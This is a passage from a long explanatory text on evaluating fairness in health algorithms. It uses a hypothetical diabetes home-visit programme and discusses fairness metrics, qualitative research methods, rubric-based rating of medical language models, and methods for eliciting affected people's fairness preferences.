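| Predictive value | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant information, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet it fails ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including statistical parity, equal detection and equal predictive value, even though heads are equally common in both rooms. It fails them because the coins in the second room have chances of heads closer to 50%, which makes them harder to predict. If a perfectly fair algorithm can fail a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion, so calibration within groups is the only one of the eleven that this example does not rule out.

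This conclusion covers only whether predictions are unfair to individuals because of their group. Hedden leaves open whether the decisions that follow are fair, and he accepts that a gap can be evidence that something is wrong. He advises looking for remedies outside the algorithm. For example, a charge for driving in a busy city may be hard on poor commuters, but the government could keep the charge and cut their income tax.

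Critics have questioned how far the coins resemble real systems. In a summary of their reply for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one group accepts that the criteria are not necessary for fairness in every automated system. But they say Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most systems in use today, and that the criteria may be necessary for some of the most common ones.

The diabetes model differs from the coins because a medical record contains only what somebody wrote down, while the marking on a coin contains everything there is to know about its chances. If the model is less accurate at identifying cases in B because people there rarely see a doctor, the city could collect better information. An evaluator who finds a gap should therefore check whether people in one group are really harder to predict, as in the second room, or whether the health system has paid less attention to them.

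*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that even calibration is unnecessary for fairness, because people do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias. Calibration is certainly not enough to make a system fair. The care management algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated for Black and white patients, but cost was the wrong outcome to predict.

### Algorithms that work better for disadvantaged groups

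In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) defend what they call affirmative algorithms, which perform better for traditionally disadvantaged groups than for others. They argue that patients have a complaint about fairness only if the final decision is unfair, and that in most of health care a clinician makes that decision with the algorithm's help.

Grote and Keeling consider an algorithm that estimates knee pain from X-rays. Researchers developed the usual grading system in a white British population decades ago, and it accounts for little of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients in the United States report. The new algorithm learned from a more diverse group of patients and their own reports of pain, and it accounts for much more of it. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the algorithm is also less accurate for white patients.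 Suppose a doctor is right for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, and the algorithm is right for 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients.

| Arrangement | Accuracy (Black / white patients) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor always defers to the algorithm | 90% / 70% | The final decisions are unfair |
| The doctor and the algorithm average their scores | 80% / 80% | Lower accuracy than a good division of labour |
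| The algorithm assesses Black patients and the doctor assesses white patients | 90% / 90% | Degrading to Black patients |
| The doctor defers when unsure, if the algorithm is confident | 90% / 90% | Both have to assess every patient |

Giving Black patients a machine and white patients a doctor can do very well on equal accuracy, but Grote and Keeling reject the arrangement as degrading. It would also give doctors no reason to examine their own prejudices. This case tests the principle that equal accuracy is enough for fairness, because anyone who holds that principle has to revise it or defend the arrangement.

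The accuracies are idealised, because averaging two people's scores does not generally average their accuracies, and deferring works only if the doctor and the algorithm can each identify the cases they are likely to get wrong. People also do not reliably correct an algorithm's bias. Grote and Keeling cite an experiment on criminal justice in which people judged Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score.

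Even when no clinician reviews each prediction, the final outcome depends on more than the model. Suppose that after the home visits, family doctors find half of the remaining cases in A but only a quarter of those in B, where people see doctors less often. Under the equal detection plan, 80% of people with diabetes in A and 70% in B would end up with a diagnosis. Under the most cases plan, the figure would be about 75% in both districts, even though the plan's detection rates are unequal.

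Grote and Keeling attach conditions to this, including good evidence that the algorithm works in practice and regular audits to check that its use has not drifted. The knee algorithm could do harm if the extra pain came from stress or heavy work rather than the knee itself, because more patients would then have surgery that did not help.

*On the Site of Predictive Justice (2023)*, a handout for a conference talk, argues that predictive models have to meet their own standard of justice, separate from the standards for decisions, and that the engineers are responsible for meeting it. A separate standard is useful in practice because developers may have no influence over what a health department does with their model, and without one, a department could always excuse a bad model by promising to fix the consequences later. An evaluator can report the model's own gaps alongside the final outcomes.

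### Stigma, coercion and past neglect

Under the most cases plan, nurses visit 21% of residents in B and 9% in A, so people may come to think of B as the diabetes district. Hedden notes that even a fair algorithm can strengthen harmful stereotypes by drawing attention to statistics about a group, and that explaining the social causes of a higher risk may not fully prevent this. The stigma would affect everyone in B, including residents no nurse visits, so measures of benefit that cover only ill people will leave it out. This stigma does not by itself mean that the city should find fewer cases in B. The city could first try to reduce the harm, for instance by having nurses arrive without a marked van.

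Coercion changes who has the stronger claim. A resident can refuse the offer of a blood test. But if a health department used a model to order people to isolate during an outbreak, being flagged would be a burden, and healthy people would have a serious complaint about every false alarm. The false alarm rate and the predictive value would matter much more than they do for home visits. It is also harder to justify a model by its total benefit when the people who bear the burden had no choice. An evaluator should also check for hidden coercion, such as a rule that people who refuse a visit lose some other benefit.

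People can have a separate claim because they were neglected in the past. El-Azab and Nong (2023), in *Clinical Algorithms, Racism, and "Fairness" in Healthcare*, argue that work on fairness concentrates on models that do no harm, but generally neglects how racism shapes health and does little to repair the harm to patients. Suppose two districts have the same amount of diabetes, but one has it partly because the city closed its only clinic. Principles of equality, priority, sufficiency and need could all support treating the districts alike, since they depend only on how people are doing now. A principle of repair would favour the neglected district, but none of the metrics in the diabetes example would reflect this difference in history.

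Repair is difficult because some of the people whom the city neglected have moved away or died, and people with undiagnosed diabetes in the other district were not responsible for closing the clinic. The city therefore has reason to fund repair with new money, for example by reopening the clinic, before taking visits away from people who are also ill.

### A framework for ordering the choices

Baumann and colleagues reduce the choice of a group fairness metric to four questions:

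1. How much does each possible result help or harm the person concerned?
2. Which groups should the evaluator compare?
3. What, if anything, gives some people a stronger claim than others?
4. What pattern should the distribution follow, such as equality, maximin, priority or sufficiency?

Each standard metric corresponds to one set of answers. For equal detection, a visit counts as 1 and no visit as 0, the groups are the two districts, only people with diabetes have a claim to a visit, and the pattern of distribution is equality. An evaluator who disagrees with one of these answers can change it and get a different metric.

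Baumann and colleagues use an invented cancer drug to show why the first question matters. An untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life over the next year. A treated patient loses nothing if there are no side effects, but 0.8 years if there are. A treated patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p therefore loses 0.8 × (1 − p) years on average, which is less than 0.4 only if p is above 50%. The hospital treats exactly the patients above that threshold. Fewer of them belong to a minority group, whose members are more likely to have side effects.

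Someone who believes that everybody has the same claim to a life without cancer might want equal treatment rates. To achieve them, the hospital would have to treat more minority patients with a low chance p of avoiding side effects. A patient with p = 0.3 could expect to lose 0.56 years with the drug and 0.4 without it. The hospital would probably also turn away majority patients whom the drug would have helped. Both groups would be worse off, because the person wrongly assumed that treatment benefits everyone who receives it. Under maximin, the hospital would keep its original rule.

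Wilms and Heitz build on this framework to give each decision rule a fairness score. If the pattern is equality, the score can be the gap in average benefit between groups, which a designer tries to reduce. If the pattern is maximin, the score is the worst-off group's average benefit, which the designer tries to raise.

The framework has clear limits. It requires someone to put numbers on harms such as side effects or shame, and group averages can hide a severe loss to a few people. It has no obvious place for history or consent, and its four questions don't specify who should answer them.

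JustEFAB, a guideline that McCradden and colleagues published in 2023, covers more of a system's life. It draws on medical ethics and theories of justice, and takes a team through design and development, the choice between conflicting values, a silent trial and an evaluation in clinical use. In a silent trial, the model runs on current cases but nobody acts on its predictions. For the diabetes programme, these stages might raise the following questions:

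- **Design:** does a recorded diagnosis mean the same thing in both districts?
- **Choice between values:** which of the plans can the city justify to the people who lose by it?
- **Silent trial:** whom would the model have missed among the people whom doctors diagnosed in the meantime?
- **Evaluation in use:** who accepted a visit, and who got treatment afterwards?

The guideline is for clinical tools, so a health department has to adapt it. A silent trial in the city would reveal mistakes only about people who reached a doctor, which is a serious weakness in B. Working through the stages also doesn't settle which value should take priority. *What makes clinical machine learning fair? (2025)* develops another framework for clinical tools inductively from practice.

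### When the conclusion comes first

With five principles to choose from, an evaluator can find support for almost any plan. If the city's managers have already promised the districts equal visits, the evaluator could write an ethics section that cites only equality, because it supports that plan. Everything in the section may be true, but readers still need to judge whether the evaluator would have relied on equality if it had favoured another plan. They can judge this much better if the evaluator recorded the claims and principles before seeing the results.

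Vague principles cause a similar problem. A commitment to "advance equity" is compatible with all three plans, so it can't be a reason to choose one over the others. The evaluator should be able to name at least one realistic plan that the principle rules out.

People sometimes choose a fairness metric first and look for a theory to justify it later. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers who propose fairness measures tend not to connect them to theories of justice, or do so only superficially. An evaluator who chooses a metric because the software reports it, and then quotes Rawls in support, is also making a superficial connection. Rawls accepted inequalities that benefit the worst off, so his theory is poor support for strict parity.

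If an analysis seems to leave nobody worse off, it is probably a poor one. Compared with equal detection, the plan that finds the most cases leaves 90 more people in A undiagnosed so that nurses can find 135 more in B. Anyone who recommends this plan should be able to explain to those 90 people why it is fair.

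## Interviews, observation and documents

The argument about home visits depends on facts the city doesn't yet have: why 400 people with diabetes in district B never saw a doctor, whether nurses follow the list they get, and who decided that the programme should rely on medical records. To find out, somebody has to talk to people, watch the work and read the files.

### What to use each method for

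Interviews suit questions about experience and motives. A resident might explain that she avoids the clinic because a neighbour works at reception, or that she mistook the nurse at her door for an immigration officer. Finding out which notion of fairness people favour takes more structured methods. In a focus group, several people discuss a topic, so a researcher can hear where they agree and what they argue about. Focus groups are a poor setting for embarrassing topics, because a man who can't read the city's letters may not admit it in front of his neighbours.

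People are less reliable about their own work because they tend to describe the official procedure. An evaluator who goes out with the nurses for a week might see them skip buildings with broken lifts, or add a man they know to be ill although the model gave him a low score. Skipping those buildings takes visits away from older people, while adding the man corrects a mistake by the model, so the evaluator should record each departure from the list and the nurse's reason for it. Nurses may also behave differently while someone is watching.

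Documents can show how an agency defined the problem and who defined it. Suppose the first draft of the city's funding application promised to find diabetes "among people without a family doctor", but the final contract asked the developer to "identify high-risk residents from existing records". That change would disadvantage the people the programme was meant to help, and interviews might not reveal it because the staff who agreed to it may have left or forgotten. However, minutes tend to record what a meeting decided and leave out who objected.

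In a health equity impact assessment, an agency uses all this evidence to work out who might gain or lose from a system before it goes into use. According to the *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, the assessment should cover the risks of widening health disparities and of stigmatising particular communities. The city could proceed as follows:

1. List the groups that the visits could affect, including people with no medical record.
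2. Write down how each group might gain or lose. Residents without immigration papers, for example, might hide from an official visitor.
3. Check these suspicions against data, documents and interviews.
4. Change the plan where necessary, for instance by letting people book a visit through a community group.
5. Publish the assessment and set a date to repeat it with evidence from the first visits.

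*Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* also calls for publicly reported assessments before and during deployment, and for paid community advisory boards with decision-making authority, which makes the boards less likely to provide only symbolic reassurance. The PH-RAIC framework suggests rapid consultation for urgent decisions and longer engagement for systems that will have a greater impact or stay in use for years. Both are proposals, not evidence that assessments make systems fairer.

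### An interview study in district B

Suppose the evaluator wants to know why some adults in B don't see a doctor. A random sample of residents would include many who do, so the evaluator uses purposive sampling, which means choosing people who can help answer the question. The evaluator plans to interview 20 adults of different ages, languages and occupations who have not seen a doctor for three years, along with six clinic receptionists and nurses.

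The clinic's patient list is of little use for finding these residents. *Artificial intelligence in public health* discusses the "digital shadow", in which people whom health systems serve badly are also underrepresented in digital data. The evaluator therefore recruits through food banks, places of worship and employers, and records the reason for including each kind of person. *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from health equity professionals*, for example, explains that it sampled people who work on health equity because earlier research had covered patients' views but rarely theirs.

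The next step is to write an interview guide, a short list of open questions with possible follow-ups. The best opening questions are about events, such as "Tell me about the last time you felt ill. What did you do?" Few residents will have an opinion about the model, but they all know what they did when they were ill.

With permission, the evaluator records each interview, has it transcribed word for word and removes the names. If a recorder would frighten people, one researcher can ask the questions while another takes notes, although notes lose some of the exact wording. A department short of staff might consider having a language model conduct the interviews. *Evaluating a large language model-powered system for semi-structured interview in health research* reports that caregivers in Washington, DC found this acceptable, but researchers were present and there were no interviews by humans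 for comparison.

Two people then code the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages. They first code a few transcripts separately and compare their labels. Where the labels differ, they discuss what the speaker meant and make the code's definition more precise. Here is an invented quotation from a cleaner in B: "I went about my feet. They asked for a rent contract, and I don't have one. My sister in A does, so now I'm with her doctor, under her address."

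| Words | Code | Possible check on the data |
|---|---|---|
| "They asked for a rent contract" | Proof of address required | Which clinics in each district ask for it, and how many people do they turn away? |
| "I don't have one" | Informal housing | What share of residents in each district has no contract? |
| "under her address" | Registered in the wrong district | How many patients registered in A live in B? |

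The last code could affect every metric in the evaluation, because the evaluator had assumed that the records at least had people's districts right. If a doctor diagnoses the cleaner, her case will be recorded in A, and if the model flags her, a nurse will go to her sister's flat. The evaluator could phone a random sample of patients registered in A and ask where they live to find out how common the problem is. If it is very rare, the evaluator can keep the metrics, though the cleaner will still have no doctor near her home.

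The coders group related codes into themes, which are patterns that help answer the question. One theme might be that the address rule keeps people out. The coders then look for cases that contradict it. For example, another woman without a contract might have registered in B with no trouble because the receptionist knew her mother. The coders would have to revise the theme, since receptionists seem to decide whom the rule applies to. The evaluator would then want to know whether receptionists waive the rule more often for some ethnic groups than for others.

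The evaluator can stop when new interviews add little, a point called saturation. If the first ten interviews with residents produce 22 codes, the next five add four and the last five add none, more interviews with similar people would probably add little, but other kinds of people may still raise new issues. If all 20 residents came from one food bank, new codes might stop appearing early because the residents' lives are alike.

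### Fairness for health in Africa

Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2024), in *The Case for Globalizing Fairness*, looked for the attributes that matter when people build or import health AI in Africa. They began with a review of the literature and proposed 16 "axes of disparity", lines along which a system might serve people unequally. Four describe countries: colonial history, national income, country of origin or residence, and official language. The other twelve describe individuals:

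- race, ethnicity, ethnic language and skin tone
- religion, gender, age and sexual orientation
- literacy and education, socio-economic status, disability, and rural or urban location.

The review also notes that researchers could collect attributes such as race, ethnicity, religion, skin tone and sexual orientation, but historically have not. As a result, evaluators often can't compute metrics for them. Recording these attributes isn't always wise. The review counts 32 African countries that criminalise homosexuality, where a health dataset that included sexual orientation could put people in danger.

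Asiedu and colleagues then asked people about the list. They surveyed 672 members of the public from South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda, and interviewed experts in machine learning, public health, policy and related fields. They describe this part as qualitative research, although only the experts gave interviews.

| | Experts | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Survey of 57, of whom 28 also gave an interview | Survey of 672 |
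| Would the attributes affect how AI performs? | For each attribute, 52% to 90% thought it very or extremely likely, for Africans in general | For each attribute, 18% to 36% expected AI to perform better or worse for them personally |
| Top five attributes | Literacy and education, national income, language, rural or urban location, race | Literacy and education, rural or urban location, national income, disability, country of residence |
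| Does colonialism affect AI in former colonies? | 57% yes, 36% no, 7% maybe | 9% saw a definite link, 36% a possible one, 55% none |

In the interviews, some experts connected colonial history to economic dependence and to suspicion of foreign technology. One said that colonial powers had favoured five or six of Zambia's 72 tribes, and that those tribes' regions were still better educated and easier places to introduce new technology. Another expected English-speaking Kenya and Nigeria to move ahead faster than French-speaking Senegal and Ivory Coast. But an Ethiopian participant saw no connection, because Ethiopia had never been a colony, and a Ghanaian blamed corrupt leadership instead.

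An evaluator who compared only the categories that American law protects would have missed several of these attributes, including literacy, rural location and income. Some of those categories, such as race, would also work badly. According to the review, about 80% of Africans count as racially Black, so a comparison by race would place most patients in one group and hide differences among more than 3,000 ethnic groups. Most Africans identify more readily with an ethnic group than with a race.

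Colonial history is harder to use because Kenyans share it, so it can't serve as a sensitive attribute for comparing patients within Kenya. It can help explain why foreign funders choose certain diseases to study, or why one region has more hospitals than another, and the evaluator can then compare the regions.

The gap between experts and the public is less striking given that the two groups answered different questions and that interviewers could probe the experts' answers on colonialism, as Asiedu and colleagues acknowledge. The survey was open only to people who had finished secondary school, read technical English very well and had some familiarity with AI. These requirements excluded many of the people most at risk on the attribute that both groups ranked first.

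The researchers also chose the attributes before the interviews. They report that no others emerged as significant themes, but interviews about a fixed list, with a focus on colonialism, are a weak way to find attributes missing from it. All the answers are opinions about what AI would do, so an evaluator would still have to test them on a given tool.

### Fieldwork on tuberculosis screening

Researchers have also begun to study systems in use. Several tuberculosis programmes use software that scores chest X-rays for the likelihood of the disease. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the World Health Organization endorses this software only for people aged 15 and over.

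*Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* describes fieldwork in Tondo, a district of Manila, where Médecins Sans Frontières used the software in a tuberculosis screening campaign. Between January and April 2023, researchers observed the work and held interviews and focus groups with staff, doctors, community leaders and people who came for screening. Staff said the software let them screen more people and helped them make decisions, but that the change in their roles was difficult at first. The people they screened found the process convenient.

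*Operational feasibility of the ultra-portable digital X-rays with Computer-Aided Detection*, a study in eight Nigerian states, used purposive sampling to choose participants by role. This was sound for a feasibility study because radiographers could describe operating the equipment, radiologists could judge the images and readings, and clients could say whether they found the screening acceptable.

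It is less suitable for studying fairness, because all the clients had already had an X-ray. Someone who stayed at home because she feared a diagnosis would not have been eligible. In Manila, community leaders could perhaps speak for such people, but only second-hand. The focus groups on the Rhode Island overdose map had a similar gap, since all the participants were staff. An evaluator checking whether screening reaches people fairly could return to the same streets and interview those who saw the X-ray team and didn't go.

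### Rating what a language model writes

When a health chatbot answers a question in several paragraphs, there is often no label to score the answer against, so evaluators ask people to judge it against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and count the judgements. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and detailed version of this method, developed at Google to test Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model.

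Their rubric covers six kinds of bias. An answer can be inaccurate for some groups, leave out their experiences, use stereotypes, ignore social causes of ill health, accept a prejudiced premise in the question, or withhold information or opportunities from some people. The researchers wrote the rubric with a panel of nine equity experts, discussed it with five physicians and revised it after trials. They wrote the item about prejudiced premises after reading the model's mistakes and noticing that it often failed to object to such premises.

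Raters applied the rubric to single answers, to pairs of answers to the same question, and to answers to two questions that differed only in a detail such as the patient's race. In the third task, they first had to say whether the ideal answers should differ. This is better than only checking whether the answer changes, because a changed detail can justify different advice, as when a patient with a fever lives in a country with malaria.

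EquityMedQA is a collection of 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. Eleven physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the American public supplied 17,099 ratings. The equity experts saw bias in 12.6% of answers to EquityMedQA questions and in 3.0% of answers to ordinary health questions.

On a mixed set of 240 questions, the physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and the equity experts in 22.0%. Members of the public reported bias more often than either group, and younger members did so more often than older ones. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the public may have drawn on a wider range of experience or been cautious about answers they lacked the expertise to judge. An agency that asked only physicians would have recorded much less bias.

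All the groups of raters can miss the same problem. One Med-PaLM 2 answer repeated the false belief that Black and white patients' skin differs in thickness, but only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended the old race-adjusted formula for kidney function. A majority vote would have passed all of these answers. Fatigue may partly explain this, since physicians and equity experts typically spent little more than a minute on each item.

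### How much raters agree

Measures of agreement between raters correct for chance agreement, and the result depends on how they do it. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of 100 answers as biased, but only one answer is flagged by both. They agree on 92 answers, the one they both flagged and the 91 that neither flagged.

- Randolph's kappa assumes that two raters would agree on half the answers by chance. It gives (0.92 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.84, which looks excellent.
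- Krippendorff's alpha takes into account that flags are rare, so that chance alone would produce about 90.5% agreement. It gives (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.16, which looks terrible.

Pfohl and colleagues used both measures and found generally modest agreement on the first and poor agreement on the second. They argue that low agreement does not necessarily mean the ratings are poor, because people with different backgrounds notice different things. That is a reason to have several people read each answer and to look into a flag raised by only one rater before discarding it.

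A high pass rate can hide low agreement between raters. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) reports that 147 of 150 answers from a maternal health assistant met the standard for a pass. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement was 0.31 for clarity and 0.04 for safety. Agreement scores can be low when nearly every answer is rated well, so these figures don't prove that the answers were unsafe. But the safety ratings don't reliably show which answers were safer than others.

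### Whose standards the rubric contains

Later rubrics are often longer and more specific. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, has 23 criteria, two of which concern equity: attention to social determinants of health and avoidance of bias. Physicians wrote criteria for each of the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench (2025).

Specific criteria can assume where the patient lives. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to grade 244 answers from Myna Bolo, a reproductive health chatbot for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The scores were consistently low, although local health workers had rated several answers highly. Two reviewers read the answers and grouped the problems into themes. In one case, the chatbot correctly said that no Indian law forbids breastfeeding in public, but lost marks for not mentioning American law. In another,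 it recommended low-mercury fish sold in India, while the rubric required a list from the American market.

At least one low mark was fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed and crying every day, and asked for medicines or home remedies. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. Dey and colleagues object that the rubric required the names of drugs that Indian women can't get without a prescription. That objection is reasonable, but the chatbot's answer still wasn't good. The reviewers were also co-authors, and the charity that built the chatbot checked their themes.

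Translating a rubric does not remove such assumptions. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had physicians adapt 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, drugs and insurance rules. They graded 18 models with this version and with a plain machine translation. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the grading. An agency that looked only at the ranking of the models would have missed these changes, because the ranking stayed similar.

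In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) began by interviewing representatives of five Indian health organisations about what people want to know and what makes an answer good or bad. They revised their interview questions after each interview until they judged that they had reached saturation. They coded their notes into 15 topics and then eight broader themes. Paid workers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, including one about what to do when older women at home say that a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Native speakers then rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and apparent accuracy.

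This brought in problems a clinician might not have thought of, but the "community" was a fairly narrow group. The 15 people who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had been to university. They also cannot be relied on to catch a plausible medical error, so ratings like theirs need to be combined with a clinician's.

Because human ratings are expensive, developers increasingly use language models as judges. Hamna and colleagues found that two such judges gave nearly everything high marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other and only 0.13 with the human ratings. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot answers that left out something a patient needed to know. The models did little or no better than chance, and when they agreed with clinicians that an answer was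 incomplete, their reasons fully matched the clinicians' in only 24.6% of cases. The newest of the three models was GPT-5 Mini from August 2025, so stronger models may do better.

The automated judge in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) gave more encouraging results, differing from human raters on bias about as much as the raters differed from each other. But a judge that matches the average rater may also miss errors that the average rater misses, such as the one about skin thickness.

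### How to tell good qualitative work from bad

Interviews have no equivalent of a confidence interval, but readers can still check several things:

- Do the reasons for choosing participants fit the question, and who is missing?
- Can a reader follow the path from quotations to codes and themes?
- Did more than one person code the material, and how did they settle their differences?
- Does the report include cases that don't fit?
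- Do the researchers state their own interest in the result?

Asiedu and colleagues describe their origins and note that eight of them work on fairness at an American corporation. *Translating algorithmic fairness into health practice* also discloses weaknesses, including a main coder who had helped develop the framework under evaluation and a lack of proof of saturation.

A convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to reach. In district B this might be people in the clinic's waiting room, who are not avoiding the doctor. Even if their interviews were honest and detailed, the evaluator would learn almost nothing about the 400 people without a diagnosis.

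Leading questions produce the answers the researcher expects. "How has the city's neglect affected your health?" assumes that there was neglect and that it did harm. The interviewer's position can also bias answers. Someone who has just had a free visit from a city nurse may not want to criticise the programme to another city employee, so it helps if the interviewer comes from outside the department.

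The number of quotations about a problem also doesn't show how common it is. If 12 of the 20 residents mention proof of address, this doesn't mean that 60% of people in B have trouble with it, because the evaluator chose these 20 for not seeing a doctor. One talkative man might also supply half the quotations on a topic. To find out how common the problem is, the city could survey a random sample of adults in B. If 48 of 400 had no proof of address, the share would be 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%.

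## Asking affected people which fairness notion fits

Interviews about people's experiences can reveal why residents of district B avoid the doctor, but not how they think the city should divide its 3,000 visits. To find that out, the evaluator needs elicitation, a structured way of learning which fairness notion people favour and why. Researchers have tried survey experiments, workshops and citizens' juries on questions about AI, often using bank loans as the example. A health department can use the same methods, though the results of those studies may not apply to it. How much authority residents' preferences should have over the final decision is a separate question.

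### Whom to ask

The city's choice affects residents with undiagnosed diabetes, healthy residents who may not want a nurse at the door, and the nurses themselves. The two districts' interests also conflict. If the city consulted only B because B has more disease, it would leave out the other district, which gets fewer visits under two of the three plans.

People the system misses are the hardest to include. The 400 people with diabetes in B who never saw a doctor make up 2% of the two districts' 20,000 residents. A random sample of 200 residents would contain about four of them, if they replied, and nobody would know which four. The evaluator can invite people whose diabetes was diagnosed late, for example after an infected foot put them in hospital, since they know what it is like to be missed. The food banks and employers that helped find interviewees can also pass on invitations to people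 without a doctor. Reserving places for both groups and covering lost wages would help, because an open invitation mostly attracts people with free time and an interest in the subject.

### Showing residents the three plans

Few residents will have a view on equal opportunity or statistical parity, but most can judge what happens to people. A card for the diabetes programme could look like this:

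| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' visits in district A | 1,500 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Nurses' visits in district B | 1,500 | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| 1,000 people in A have diabetes and don't know it. Nurses find: | 675 | 600 | 510 |
| 2,000 people in B have diabetes and don't know it. Nurses find: | 1,050 | 1,200 | 1,335 |
| People whose diabetes the nurses miss | 1,275 | 1,200 | 1,155 |

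The plans have numbers instead of names because a name like "equal detection" sounds fair before anyone has read the figures. The card also gives the number of people with diabetes next to the number found. Without that total, a resident might see only that Plan 2 misses more people in B and conclude that it neglects the district. If the card gave only rates, Plan 2 would look perfectly even, and residents would not see that it misses more people in B.

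Units can also change how large a sacrifice looks. Plan 2 classifies 88.0% of residents correctly and Plan 3 classifies 88.45%. Losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy for equal detection seems trivial, but it means the nurses miss diabetes in 45 more people.

Individual cases show how a plan treats particular people, which the totals don't. The evaluator might describe a man in A with a 30% risk of diabetes and a woman in B with a 45% risk, and explain that under Plan 2 a nurse visits him but not her. A second case could describe two people with diabetes, one in B who has a 67% chance of a visit under Plan 3 and one in A who has a 51% chance. The first case makes Plan 2 look unfair and the second makes Plan 3 look unfair, so participants should see both, in an order that varies from person to person.

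People may choose a plan for reasons other than the fairness notion behind it. One resident may pick Plan 3 because it finds the most people, and another because B is poorer. The evaluator can ask for their reasons, or repeat the question with A as the poorer district, which would probably change the second resident's choice. People who are unsure may also choose Plan 2 as a compromise because it lies between the other two. To check for this, the evaluator could add a fourth plan that sends even more visits to B and see whether support moves towards Plan 3. Participants should also be able to reject every plan, for instance if they would prefer a walk-in clinic.

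### The EARN process

Explain, Ask, Review, Negotiate (EARN) is a process for choosing fairness metrics with people who have no background in AI. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) tried it with 18 people and a model that rates bank customers as good or bad credit risks. Each person attended two one-hour sessions, one alone with a researcher and one in a team.

1. Explain: the person explores eight metrics with an interactive tool. Six compare groups or combinations of groups, and two concern individuals.
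2. Ask: the person ranks their three preferred metrics, says how much unfairness they would tolerate, and gives reasons.
3. Review: the team goes over the definitions together.
4. Negotiate: the team selects or defines a metric that every member can accept.

The tool made the metrics concrete by linking them to individual customers. For each group metric, users could open a view with one picture per customer, sorted into coloured blocks, and see which blocks were used in the calculation. They could also change a customer's rating and see how the metrics changed.

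Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, which meant comparing groups among customers with, for example, similar jobs or credit histories. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which the tool tested by changing only a customer's age, gender or foreign-worker status. Five chose consistency, which requires similar customers to get similar ratings. Two people had tied first choices, and nobody put plain statistical parity first. On average, participants would accept a gap of 9.3 percentage points between groups.

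One participant noted that the favourite fairness notion, which compares only customers with similar histories, can hide a disadvantage because age affects credit history and employment. The same problem would arise in the city if the evaluator compared residents with similar medical histories, because people in B who avoid doctors have few entries in their records.

For the team sessions, the researchers put people with similar preferences into different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. The first team voted out the less popular metrics, then split evenly between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It chose conditional statistical parity as the general rule and counterfactual fairness for reconsidering individual complaints. In the second team, everyone presented their choices but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because members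 would accept only a unanimous result. The team then combined conditional statistical parity with both individual metrics. The third team held a debate, with two people doing much of the arguing. It chose the same two metrics as the first team but put counterfactual fairness first.

All three teams reached agreement without help from the researchers, but they did it by combining metrics. The instructions encouraged this by requiring unanimous approval and allowing teams to define new metrics. Teams did not have to show that a model could satisfy the combination. Eight of the 18 people found the tool mentally demanding, and one called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting".

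The city could adapt the first team's solution by dividing most visits according to a group rule and reserving some for residents who ask why they didn't get one. This would not help people who have never heard of the programme.

A group that cannot agree may have to vote, and the result can depend on the voting rule. Suppose 30 residents rank the city's plans. Twelve prefer equal visits, then equal detection, then most cases. Eleven have the reverse order. Seven prefer equal detection, then most cases, then equal visits.

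| Voting rule | Winning plan |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | Equal visits, with 12 |
| Run-off between the two plans with the most first choices | Most cases, by 18 votes to 12 |
| Three points for a first choice, two for a second, one for a third | Equal detection, with 67 points against 59 and 54 |

Luo and colleagues suggest a points system like the last one for teams that cannot agree, but they are wary of solving a social problem with a technical device. If the city plans to hold a vote, it should publish the rule before anyone sees the rankings.

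### Choosing the attributes and the tolerated gaps

EARN fixed the attributes in advance. A second study using the same credit data, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), let people choose the attributes too. Each participant worked one-on-one with a researcher for nearly two hours. Participants picked and ranked the attributes they thought mattered for fairness, matched each one with a metric or a definition of their own, and set the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept.

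The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. The other four cared mainly about which information a bank should use to judge whether someone can repay a loan, so their answers did not fit a study of unfair outcomes. A health department should keep such answers, because residents may also object to the information a model uses, such as their supermarket purchases.

The researchers did not tell participants what credit rating they would get, because earlier work had found that people consider a system fairer when it decides in their favour. The city could similarly call the districts North and South without revealing which is which. But residents could not then use what they know about their own district, such as when the last bus leaves the clinic. The evaluator could ask once with the names hidden and again with them revealed, then ask anyone who switched why they did.

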